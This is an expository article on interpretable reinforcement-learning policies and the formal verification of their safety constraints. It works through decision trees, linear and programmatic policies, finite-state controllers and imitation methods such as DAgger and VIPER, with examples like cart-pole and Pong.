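# Interpretable Policy Classes and the Verification of Learned Decision Rules

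## What is a learned decision rule, and what is a constraint on it?

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state a system can observe. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C follows one, and so does the software that steers a drone. Engineers still write many such rules by hand, but in reinforcement learning a computer program searches for the rule. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts the rule to increase the reward. The result is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a person cannot tell from looking at the weights what the network will do in an untested state.

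Researchers have responded in two ways. Some restrict the search to rules that people can read, such as decision trees, lists of if-then rules or short programs. Others work on formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a rule meets a stated requirement in every case a model covers. Both groups often study the same rules, since rules with a simple structure tend to be easier to check. According to *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026), decision trees are appealing for safety-critical work because people can inspect their predictions and formally verify them.

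### States, actions and return

The usual model of a task with successive decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over start states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. In some work, a policy instead returns probabilities over actions, but Kohler and colleagues call interpreting such randomised policies an open problem, and every policy in the examples below returns a single action.

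Learning maximises the expected return, the average over chance of all the rewards in a run:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with aₜ = π(sₜ)

The discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, makes a late reward count for less than an early one.

Kohler and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world of four cells, two by two, in a square whose coordinates x and y run from 0 to 2. The system can move in four directions. All rewards are 0 except for actions in the bottom right cell, which is the goal. A decision tree with a single test solves the task:

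- if x ≤ 1, move right;
- otherwise, move down.

From the top left cell, where x = 0.5, the test holds and the system moves right. Now x = 1.5, so the test fails and the system moves down into the goal. From the bottom left cell, the system moves right into the goal. No policy reaches the goal sooner from any cell, so none has a higher return. If each action in the goal earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the return from the top left cell is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1.

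A policy class is the set of all policies of one form. Four cells with four possible moves each allow 4⁴ = 256 policies. Trees with at most one test on x or y can express only 28 of them, though at least one of those happens to be optimal here. In a larger task, the best tree of a given size may yield less reward than the best policy overall. Training a tree, whether from rewards or by imitating a neural network, means searching within the class.

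### The cart-pole task

One small control problem recurs throughout this literature. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the task is to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a software library of test tasks, defines the version that most researchers use. The state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right, both with a fixed force. All four variables start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05.

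Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches the step limit, which is 500 in the current version and 200 in the older one. The undiscounted return is therefore the number of steps the run lasts.

Very simple policies can do well at the cart-pole task. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees on a variant in which the cart should also move to the right. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward of 200.

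### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a requirement that the policy's decisions, or the behaviour they produce, must meet regardless of the return. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined problem as maximising J(π) over the policies π in a class Π, subject to f(π) ≤ 0, where f(π) is positive when the policy breaks the constraint. An engineer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but then a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh the penalty.

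Wachi and colleagues review seven common choices of f, most of them variations on cost and probability. The table covers a wider range. In it, sₜ is the state after t decisions, n is the last step that matters, S₀ is the set of start states, and Safe, Goal and Error are sets of states that whoever writes the constraint must specify.

| Constraint | Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single decision | for every s: if distance(s) < 10 m, then π(s) ≠ accelerate | A driver never accelerates when closer than 10 m to the car ahead |
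| Invariance | for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n: sₜ ∈ Safe | A refrigerator stays between 2 and 6 °C all day |
| Reach-avoid | for every s₀ in S₀: sₜ ∈ Goal for some t ≤ n, and sₜ ∉ Error for every t ≤ n | A car gets into the garage without touching the wall |
| Stability | for every s₀ in a region U: sₜ → s* as t → ∞ | A marble let go in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom |
| Robustness at a state ŝ | π(s) = π(ŝ) for every s whose variables each differ from those of ŝ by at most ε | An error of one gram on the scales does not change the postage |
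| Bound on the probability of failure | P(sₜ ∈ Error for some t ≤ n) ≤ δ | At most one delivery in a thousand ends with a broken parcel |
| Bound on expected cost | E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ | An electric car's trips use less energy, on average, than the battery holds |
| Fairness | π(s) = π(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in a protected attribute | A bank gives the same answer to two applicants who differ only in sex |

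Some of these formulas mention only π. Anyone who has the policy can check the 10 m rule, robustness or the fairness condition without knowing how the world responds to an action, and Bastani and colleagues say they study robustness mainly for that reason. Checking formulas that contain sₜ requires a model of what happens next. Formulas that mention only π guarantee less, however. A car that obeys the 10 m rule at every moment can still roll into the car ahead, because the rule forbids one action, not the collision itself.

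For cart-pole, the natural invariance constraint defines Safe as all states with the pole within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center. The choice of n, the number of steps for which the constraint must hold, matters a good deal. Bastani and colleagues state their cart-pole requirement for all future steps but prove it for ten. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) set n at 200 in *VESPA*, a method for checking and repairing tree policies.

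*Verification in the Loop* (2021) defines a reach-avoid constraint as requiring that the system never enter the unsafe set and that it reach the goal set within a finite time. This rules out policies that stay safe by doing nothing, such as a car that never leaves its parking space, which would satisfy most invariance constraints. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this notation, "(not Error) until Goal" requires the system to avoid errors only until it reaches the goal, so a car that hits the garage wall after crossing the threshold would satisfy it. The formula in the table requires the system to avoid errors up to step n.

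Stability requires the system to settle at a target state s*, not just stay within limits. The region U from which it does so is the region of attraction. Bastani and colleagues trained a cart-pole policy, aiming to prove stability, but found that neither the neural network nor the tree they extracted from it was stable, although the tree earned the full reward. The reward only required the pole to stay above a given height, so a policy lost no reward if the pole swayed forever within that limit.

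In the grid world, the tree's threshold is at x = 1, so its move at x = 0.5 is robust to measurement errors of up to 0.5. At x = 0.99 the margin is only 0.01. Any policy that uses two different actions over a continuous range has to switch somewhere, and the margin shrinks to zero as the state approaches that point. Requiring the same ε at every state therefore makes little sense, and people who use this constraint choose the states where it should hold.

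When outcomes are random, a decision rule can satisfy a constraint on an average but violate one on a probability. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. Suppose the battery holds 50 kWh, half of the trips need 30 kWh and the other half need 60 kWh. The expected energy use is 45 kWh, which is within the limit, but the car runs out of energy on half of its trips. A low enough bound on the probability that a trip needs more than 50 kWh would rule this out.

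With costs that count visits to unsafe states, the two bounds stand in a fixed relation, which Wachi and colleagues give as an inequality:

P(at least one unsafe visit) ≤ E[number of unsafe visits]

A run with one or more such visits adds exactly one to the count on the left and at least one to the count on the right. A limit on expected visits therefore also limits the probability of failure, but the reverse does not hold. If one run in a hundred enters the unsafe set and stays there for 50 steps, the probability is 0.01 while the expected number of visits is 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about robots that must keep the probability of a collision during a run below a threshold. A well-chosen cost can imply this bound, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Reach-avoid also has a probabilistic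 version. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) requires the policy, from every start state, to reach a target set and avoid an unsafe set with probability at least a specified ρ.

The fairness condition in the table compares pairs of people. A bank might prefer to compare groups, and require that the approval rates for men and women differ by no more than a few percentage points. A policy that does not use an applicant's sex automatically satisfies the pairwise condition, but it can still fail the group condition if it relies on income or occupation. The group condition also depends on who applies, so checking the policy alone is not enough to verify it.

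### Reading, testing and proving

A person can check whether a policy meets a constraint by reading the rule, testing it on sample cases, or proving that the constraint holds for every case.

Reading is enough to verify the grid-world policy, because anyone can trace all four cells in their head, which amounts to a proof. The cart-pole tree has only one test and is just as quick to read, but a reader can't tell from the tree alone whether the pole stays up for 200 steps, because that depends as much on the physics of the cart as on the tree.

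Testing means running the policy and observing whether it breaks the constraint. Manganaris and colleagues use the word falsification for a directed search for a counterexample, a concrete case in which the policy breaks the constraint. Finding one proves that the policy can break the constraint, but failing to find one does not guarantee that it never will. For example, 50 independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent.

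Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node decision tree from a neural network that played a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a bouncing ball in play. The network had a perfect score over 50 runs, and the tree also played perfectly. The researchers then wrote "the ball always comes back up" as a logical formula and gave its negation to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied. The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. From this counterexample, the researchers knew where to look in the tree and could find the region of states where it took a clearly bad action.

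The reliability of a checker's verdict depends on two properties, soundness and completeness. A checker is sound if the constraint holds in the model whenever the checker returns "safe". It is complete if it returns "safe" whenever the constraint holds. In toy Pong, the motion of the ball and paddle is piecewise linear, so the solver can decide the formula exactly and return either a proof or a genuine counterexample. For most physical systems, including cart-pole, the solver can't decide the formula exactly, and tools give up completeness to keep soundness.

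They do this by over-approximation, which means replacing the true set of states the system can enter with a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. Suppose two variables are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. The true states form a diagonal line, and the smallest axis-aligned box around them is the whole unit square. If the square contains no error states, neither does the line, so a result of "safe" proves that the system cannot enter an error state. If the only error states in the square are in a corner away from the line, the tool reports "unsafe" even though the system never reaches them.

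This affects how to interpret a cart-pole result from König and colleagues. They found that none of the trees they tested with near-maximal return passed verification for 200 steps, and that for one of them the proof covered only 27 steps. They conclude that return is a poor proxy for safety, even when the reward fully covers the constraint. This is right about proven safety. But their checker over-approximates, and they acknowledge that an "unsafe" verdict may be inaccurate, so the failure at step 28 could be a false alarm. To show that the pole really falls, someone would have to find a start state from which running the policy makes it fall.

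## Which forms of policy can a person read?

Reading a policy can mean working out by hand which action it gives in one state, or going through the whole rule and knowing what it does in every state. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton counts both as simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a model will output. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, because a policy can be easy to read in one sense and hard in the other. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves gives an action after ten comparisons, but few people would read all 1,024 leaves. Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by computing time per action. Small networks could beat trees with a similar number of parameters when it was measured by the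 length of the written-out policy.

How much a policy class can express in a few lines depends mostly on what a single test may refer to. A test may refer to one variable, a weighted sum of several, a relation between two objects, or an earlier event in the run.

### Decision trees

An axis-aligned decision tree compares one variable with one threshold at each test, as the grid-world tree did. Each leaf covers a box of states, with an interval for every variable, so a person can state its rule in a sentence, such as "if the pole leans more than 2° to the right and the cart is moving left, push right." These trees work well when the right action changes at fixed values of single variables, but badly when it depends on how two variables compare.

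Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and the policy should take one action when y is greater than x and another otherwise. The boundary is the diagonal of the unit square, and the single test y − x > 0 reproduces it exactly. A tree that tests weighted sums like this one is called an oblique decision tree.

An axis-aligned tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. For ten equal steps, nine tests on x cut the square into ten vertical strips. Each strip then needs its own test on y, with the threshold at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip, from 0.05 in the leftmost strip to 0.95 in the rightmost. That makes 19 tests and 20 leaves. No tree can produce this staircase with fewer tests, because its 9 vertical and 10 horizontal edges lie on 19 different lines and each test supplies only one line.

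The tree is still wrong on two triangles in every strip. Each has two sides of length 0.05 and an area of 0.00125, so the twenty triangles cover 2.5% of the square. In general, a tree with n steps needs 2n − 1 tests and has an error of 1/(4n). Reducing the error to 0.1% would take 250 steps and 499 tests.

A single decision still takes only five comparisons, four to find the strip and one to choose the action, but the whole tree becomes long. The 2.5% figure can also be misleading, because a run does not visit all states equally often. A controller that balances something tends to keep the state close to the switching line, where the triangles are.

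Many tasks tolerate such errors, though. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without losing reward. They started from trees that imitate neural networks and have up to 1,024 leaves, and they write that such policies "often remain too large for reliable human understanding". Some of that size is unnecessary, because training does not penalize superfluous tests. Even the cart-pole tree grew far beyond what the task needed, and some tests led to the same action whatever their result, so removing them changes no decision. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but concede that a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure variables.

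Oblique tests can shorten a policy dramatically. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, report a cart-pole policy with a single test that keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity
         - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

A staircase version that cuts each of three variables into ten slices and tests the fourth in every cell would need 1,999 tests.

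The short version still takes some work to understand. If the cart is centred and nothing moves, the action switches at an angle of −0.024 radians, so the policy pushes left once the pole leans more than about 1.4° to the left. That is easier to accept than the weight on position, which makes the rule favour pushing the cart further right the further it is to the right of the centre. The same thing happens when balancing a broom on one hand. To bring the broom back to the left, the hand first moves right, so that the broom tips left and the hand can follow it. A reader who doesn't know this might report the sign of this weight as a mistake.

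The size of a weight doesn't reliably show how much a variable affects the decision. The weight on the angle is about 21 times the weight on the position, but the angle stays below 0.21 radians during a run, while the cart can be 2.4 units from the centre. The angle therefore contributes at most about 1.4 to the sum and the position about 0.74, less than a twofold difference. User studies cited by Kohler and colleagues found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique trees and other policies built on equations.

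### Linear policies

A linear policy computes one weighted sum per action and takes the action with the highest score. Kohler and colleagues show one for MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill on the right. In most software such a policy is a saved file and a call to a "predict" function, which hides the arithmetic. The researchers "unfold" it into plain code. With names in place of their variable numbers, it comes to this:

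```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
```

Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the scores for a stationary car are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the engine pushes right. If the car is rolling left at a speed of 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the engine pushes left. If it is rolling right at the same speed, "right" again has the highest score, 0.60. The policy mostly pushes the way the car is already rolling, much as a child on a swing builds up height.

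Other parts of its behaviour are harder to see. Subtracting the score for "right" from the score for "left" gives

1.732 · position − 39.067 · velocity + 0.521,

and "left" beats "right" whenever this is positive. At position 0.4, high on the slope that leads to the goal, it is positive for every speed below about 0.031. A car that climbs too slowly there gets a push back down, presumably for a new run-up. All the information is in the three lines of code, but a reader has to combine them to find it.

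A linear policy has a fixed size, with one weight for each pair of variable and action plus one constant for each action. That is 9 numbers for MountainCar and 3,258 for the video game Seaquest, which Kohler and colleagues describe with 180 variables and 18 actions. The states in which a linear policy takes a given action always form a single region without dents or holes. So it cannot take one action in a middle band and another on both sides, which a tree can do with two tests.

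### Rule lists and rule sets

A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules. The first rule whose condition holds determines the action, and a final "else" covers the remaining states. The conditions can be as simple as those in an axis-aligned tree or as complex as those in an oblique tree.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn policies of this form for job-shop scheduling. A workshop has a number of jobs, each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and a machine can handle one operation at a time. The aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Planners have long used simple dispatching rules for this, such as "shortest processing time first". The learned program chooses among these rules as the state of the workshop changes:

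```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are. LD, JD and ST describe the balance of machine loads, the jobs' remaining times and the shortest remaining operation times, respectively. If all five values are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the workshop gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.317, the second is 0.453, and the job with the fewest operations left goes first.

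A planner can follow this calculation and already knows the three dispatching rules, but may not be able to say why ST should count for 1.84 and AM for 0.84. The conditions also have to be read in order, because the second applies only to states in which the first failed. To understand the last rule in a list of ten, a reader has to keep nine failed conditions in mind.

A rule set has no order, so each rule can be read on its own. However, the rules must cover every state and must not contradict one another where they overlap. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by growing an oblique tree and then merging neighbouring leaves into larger regions, which cannot overlap. The method is for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. A tree with one fixed action per leaf would need a new leaf for every level of force, which is the staircase problem in the output.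 ORCAID instead puts a linear formula in each region. Its model for a continuous version of MountainCar has two rules. If any of three oblique conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the position. If none holds, it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is the velocity.

The rules grow quickly with the number of variables. One of the simplest ORCAID models for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with two motors, divides all states with this condition:

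0.2 · motor1_angle + 0.7 · motor2_angle + 0.2 · x_velocity − 0.6 · y_velocity + 0.2 · motor1_speed > 0.4

When the condition fails, the torques of the two motors are:

- torque1 = 0.3 · body_angle − 0.8 · motor1_angle + motor2_angle − 0.6 · x_velocity + 0.4
- torque2 = 1.1 · body_angle − 1.4 · motor1_angle − 0.4 · motor2_angle + 0.9 · x_velocity − 0.1

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret the states that meet the condition as the power stroke, with the body folded, and the others as the recovery stroke, with the body extended. They also say the formulas show that the torques in the recovery stroke are negative, but the formulas don't establish this. ORCAID scales every variable to the range from 0 to 1. When all the variables are 0.5, the weighted sum in the condition is 0.35, so the condition fails, and the torques are 0.35 and 0. The claim may well hold for the states that the robot passes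 through in practice, but a reader can't infer it from the signs of the weights. If the people who built the method can misread one condition and two short formulas, other readers will too.

### Programs

A decision tree is a program made of nested if-then-else statements. A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short program in a restricted language, which may allow much more than comparisons. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea and defines a small language of arithmetic, conditions and operations on past sensor readings. For each task, a person also writes a sketch, a template that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves the numbers and conditions open.

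In the car-racing simulator TORCS, their sketch asked for PID controllers with a rule for switching between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects the current distance from a target, the distance accumulated over recent readings, and the current rate of change. The program that the search found for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 available sensors. Simplified, it reads:

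```
if -0.001 < track_position < 0.001: target = 0.44
else:                               target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - rpm_now)
             + 0.01  * (sum of (target - rpm) over five readings)
             + 48.79 * (rpm_previous - rpm_now)
```

The target engine speed is slightly higher when the car is on the centre line of the track than when it is off to either side, which a linear policy could not express. If the car is on the line and the engine speed is steady at 0.40, the acceleration is about 0.16. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term contributes −0.49 and the acceleration drops to about −0.33. An engineer who knows PID controllers will see at once that the program damps rapid changes, but other readers will see only three unexplained numbers.

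A program can be short because its vocabulary includes names for longer procedures. The scheduling program only needs the name "most work remaining first", but the procedure behind that name is also part of the policy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise assumes a library of standard controllers that a program can call. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the design of a policy language as a compromise, because the language must be rich enough to express optimal policies and simple enough to read, check and learn. Writing a policy as code does not guarantee that a person can read it, since Kohler and colleagues unfolded neural networks into Python as well. Readability comes from restricting which programs are allowed, and Verma and colleagues say that the language and the sketch together define what they consider interpretable.

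Some policy languages include loops, such as the one in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), where a program can combine "while", "repeat" and "if" with named perceptions such as frontIsClear() and actions such as move() and turnLeft(). A program that repeats "move, turn left" four times takes a robot around a small square. The robot may see the same empty floor at every step and still alternate between moving and turning, because its action depends on which line of the program it has reached. To predict the next action, a reader needs to know that line, which serves as a memory, as well as what the robot currently observes.

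### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller makes this memory explicit. It has a limited number of internal states and a table that gives the action and next internal state for each combination of internal state and observation. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C needs two internal states, "heating" and "idle", because at 20 °C its action depends on what it was already doing. A person can draw such a controller as circles and arrows and trace its behavior.

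Engineers choose state names like "heating" themselves, but learned controllers usually begin as recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from one step to the next. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) presents a way to insert discrete elements into a trained recurrent network so that its memory takes a finite number of values. On a computer with fixed precision, a recurrent network is already a finite-state machine, as *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, but it has far too many states to be useful to a reader. Fifteen 32-bit numbers allow 2⁴⁸⁰ combinations. Extracting a readable machine therefore means grouping many memory values into a few states, for example by how close together they lie.

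Fewer states do not always make a controller easier to understand. After a controller is extracted, the usual next step is to minimise it by merging all states that behave alike. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this can combine states with different meanings and so hide how the policy works. They simplify the larger machine only in ways that keep its key decision points. The proofs in *Differentiable Exact Learning* apply to the extracted discrete controller, and they carry over to the original network only under additional conditions.

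### Logic rules over objects

The rules so far refer to a fixed list of variables. Logic rules refer to objects and the relations between them. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, give this example from a simple video game:

```
right(agent) if type(O1, agent), type(O2, key),
                not has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1)
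```

In words, the player's character should go right if it does not have the key and the key is to its right. "To its right" means that the key's horizontal position is greater than the character's. The boundary of this condition is the diagonal from the staircase example, so an axis-aligned tree on raw coordinates would need many tests to express what the rule expresses with one relation. The symbols O1 and O2 can stand for any objects of the right type, so the rule stays the same if the game contains more keys.

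Rules of this kind become hard to handle when there are many objects, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. Some earlier methods also invented new relations without giving them a meaning. In the system of Delfosse and colleagues, even a clear rule does not determine the action alone. The system calculates a probability for each action from the weight of each rule and the probability of each fact, such as 0.8 that an object is the character. Familiar words in a rule can also hide details. Whether "closeby" is true depends on a function of the distance between two objects, and the rule does not show which distances count as close.

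### Meaningful features and raw pixels

In every class above, a rule gets its meaning from its inputs. "Angle", "available machines" and "key" refer to things people know about independently of the policy, and the rule only combines them. A camera image has no such inputs, only the brightness of each pixel, and a test on a single pixel may give a different result when an object moves slightly.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a decision tree whose features come from a neural network. In its experiments with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the input is four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The network compresses these into 16 features, F1 to F16, which the tree uses to choose an action. In one example, F13 is 6.81, above its threshold of 0.81; F7 is 0.00, below its threshold of 1.97; and F11 is 11.71, below its threshold of 20.08. The tree therefore outputs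 action 7.

Anyone can follow these three comparisons, but no one can tell from them whether the character is fleeing from a ghost or heading for food. An auditor could not even write the constraint "never move towards a ghost that is next to you" in terms of F1 to F16. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this "semantic opacity" and leave the task of giving the features a meaning to future work. They contrast this with LunarLander, a landing task where people can read the same kinds of model directly because the variables are velocities, angles and leg contacts.

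One remedy is to convert the image into a list of objects before passing it to the policy. Delfosse and colleagues get these lists from an object detector, which is usually a neural network itself. The readable rules use the detector's output, so a reader of the rules cannot tell when the detector has mislabeled an enemy as a key. Kohler and colleagues use object-based versions of Atari games in place of pixels. Pong then has 20 variables, and some fairly readable policies could solve it. Seaquest still has 180 variables, and none of their trees, linear rules or small networks solved it. Across their tasks, the number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable the policies were, by either measure.

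## How are readable policies learned, and what performance do they give up?

A policy class contains many rules, most of them useless, and a learning method has to find a good one. The result can fall short of the best possible policy because the class contains nothing better, or because the method missed something better. Write π* for the best policy of any form, π_C for the best policy in the class, and π̂ for the policy that training returns. Then

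J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J(π_C) ] + [ J(π_C) − J(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the return lost by restricting the policy class, and the second is the return lost when the search misses the best policy in that class. Take the grid world with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for each action in the goal cell and all four cells equally likely as the start. The one-test tree is optimal, with a return of 99.0, so restricting the search to one-test trees loses nothing here. If training produces the rule "always move right", the return is 49.75, and the whole loss comes from the search. In larger tasks J(π_C) is unknown, so experiments usually report only the total loss.

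Most readable policies come from imitating a neural network. Other methods train the readable policy directly on rewards, and a few search systematically through all small policies.

### Imitating a neural network

Distillation trains a simpler policy to imitate a more complex one, called the teacher, which is usually a neural network. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, runs the teacher, records each state with the teacher's action, and fits a tree to these records. The standard tree-fitting algorithm, CART, tries every variable and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this on both sides of the split.

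A tree trained by behaviour cloning eventually chooses a different action from its teacher, and the run drifts into states that the teacher never visited. For example, a teacher that always keeps the pole within one degree of upright produces no examples of how to recover from a lean of eight degrees, so the tree's action there is unreliable.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an imitation method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that fixes this by collecting data with the student in control:

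1. Run the teacher and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree, and record the action the teacher would have taken in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these records to the old ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, adds a weight for each state. DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although some cost far more than others. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and let V(s) be the value of the teacher's own choice. The weight is

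w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

Suppose there are two actions. In one state their Q-values are 10 and 9.9, so the weight is 0.1 and a mistake hardly matters. In another state they are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. In every round, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected records with probabilities proportional to the weights. It therefore samples the second state 100 times as often as the first, and CART uses its limited number of tests where mistakes matter most. After the last round, VIPER compares all the trees it has fitted and returns the best one.

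Bastani and colleagues construct a small example to show that counting disagreements with the teacher can favor the worse of two rules. A system starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left to the second-to-last cell, then turns down and collects a reward of T. The rule "always left" agrees with the teacher at every step except the turn, but earns nothing because it misses that turn. The rule "always right" disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the other end that is smaller than T by less than 1.

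For DAgger, the known limit on the return lost over T steps is about u · T · ε, where ε is the student's error rate and u is the most return a single wrong action can lose. In cart-pole one wrong action can end the run, so u can be close to T and the limit grows with T². For the weighted version, Bastani and colleagues prove a limit of T times the weighted error, which is much tighter if the student chooses the right actions in the critical states. The proof requires a learner with a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the theorem motivates VIPER but doesn't guarantee its performance.

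The weight can also overstate how much a likely mistake would lose. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, even if the only mistake the tree is likely to make loses only 0.1. Some teachers provide no Q-values, only a probability for each action, and VIPER then uses the logarithms of these probabilities. If a teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is the difference between the logarithms, 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.4. This weight measures how much more likely the teacher is to choose one action than the other, which may not reflect how much is at stake.

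In practice the weighting made a large difference to tree size. Bastani and colleagues trained trees to play the Atari game Pong from a short list of positions and speeds, with scores between −21 and 21:

| Score to reach | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Even VIPER needs six times as many nodes to raise the score from 20 to a perfect 21. Someone who wanted to read the policy might prefer the 127-node tree that scores 20.

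On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run as fast as possible, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. But that tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, which doesn't require a person to read them.

Imitation also has a flaw that no weighting of states fully removes, because the teacher's policy may be a poor target for a small tree. Kohler and colleagues demonstrate this on the grid world in a supplement to their 2026 paper, which reviewers did not necessarily check. All four actions are equally good in the goal cell, so a perfect teacher can choose "left" there. This teacher uses three actions (right, down and left), but a tree with one test has only two leaves, so it can't copy the teacher everywhere even though a tree of that size is optimal for the task. DAgger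 and VIPER both found the optimal tree less often with such a teacher than with one that broke ties at random. With exact Q-values, VIPER would give the goal cell zero weight and avoid the problem, so its failures presumably came from small errors in the learned values.

Programs can also be learned by imitation. Verma and colleagues, whose car-racing program appears above, used a neural network to guide their search for programs. According to Bastani and colleagues, neural networks outperformed those programs even on cart-pole.

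### Training a tree on rewards

Training the tree directly on rewards would avoid a misleading teacher, but trees can't be trained by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how the result would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction. If a tree's threshold moves from 0.020 to 0.021, almost all states keep their action, and the few in between switch abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Fitted Q iteration, an older approach, avoids gradients by building a new tree at every step. Bastani and colleagues tried it on cart-pole, where it averaged only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs.

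**Differentiable trees** replace each hard test with a gradual one. In place of "right if x is above the threshold, otherwise left", a soft test gives both branches a share that depends on the distance from the threshold:

share of the right branch = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − threshold))

In a soft tree, if x exceeds the threshold by 0.5, the right branch gets 62% and the left branch 38%. The output is a mixture of all the leaves, and each test usually looks at a weighted sum of all variables. Gradient descent works well on such a tree, but the result is hardly easier to read than a small neural network. To make the tree readable, researchers keep only one variable per test and send every state fully down one branch. This changes the policy after training, sometimes drastically. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues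 (2024) found that the soft tree balanced the pole in cart-pole for all 500 steps, while its readable version lasted 128.

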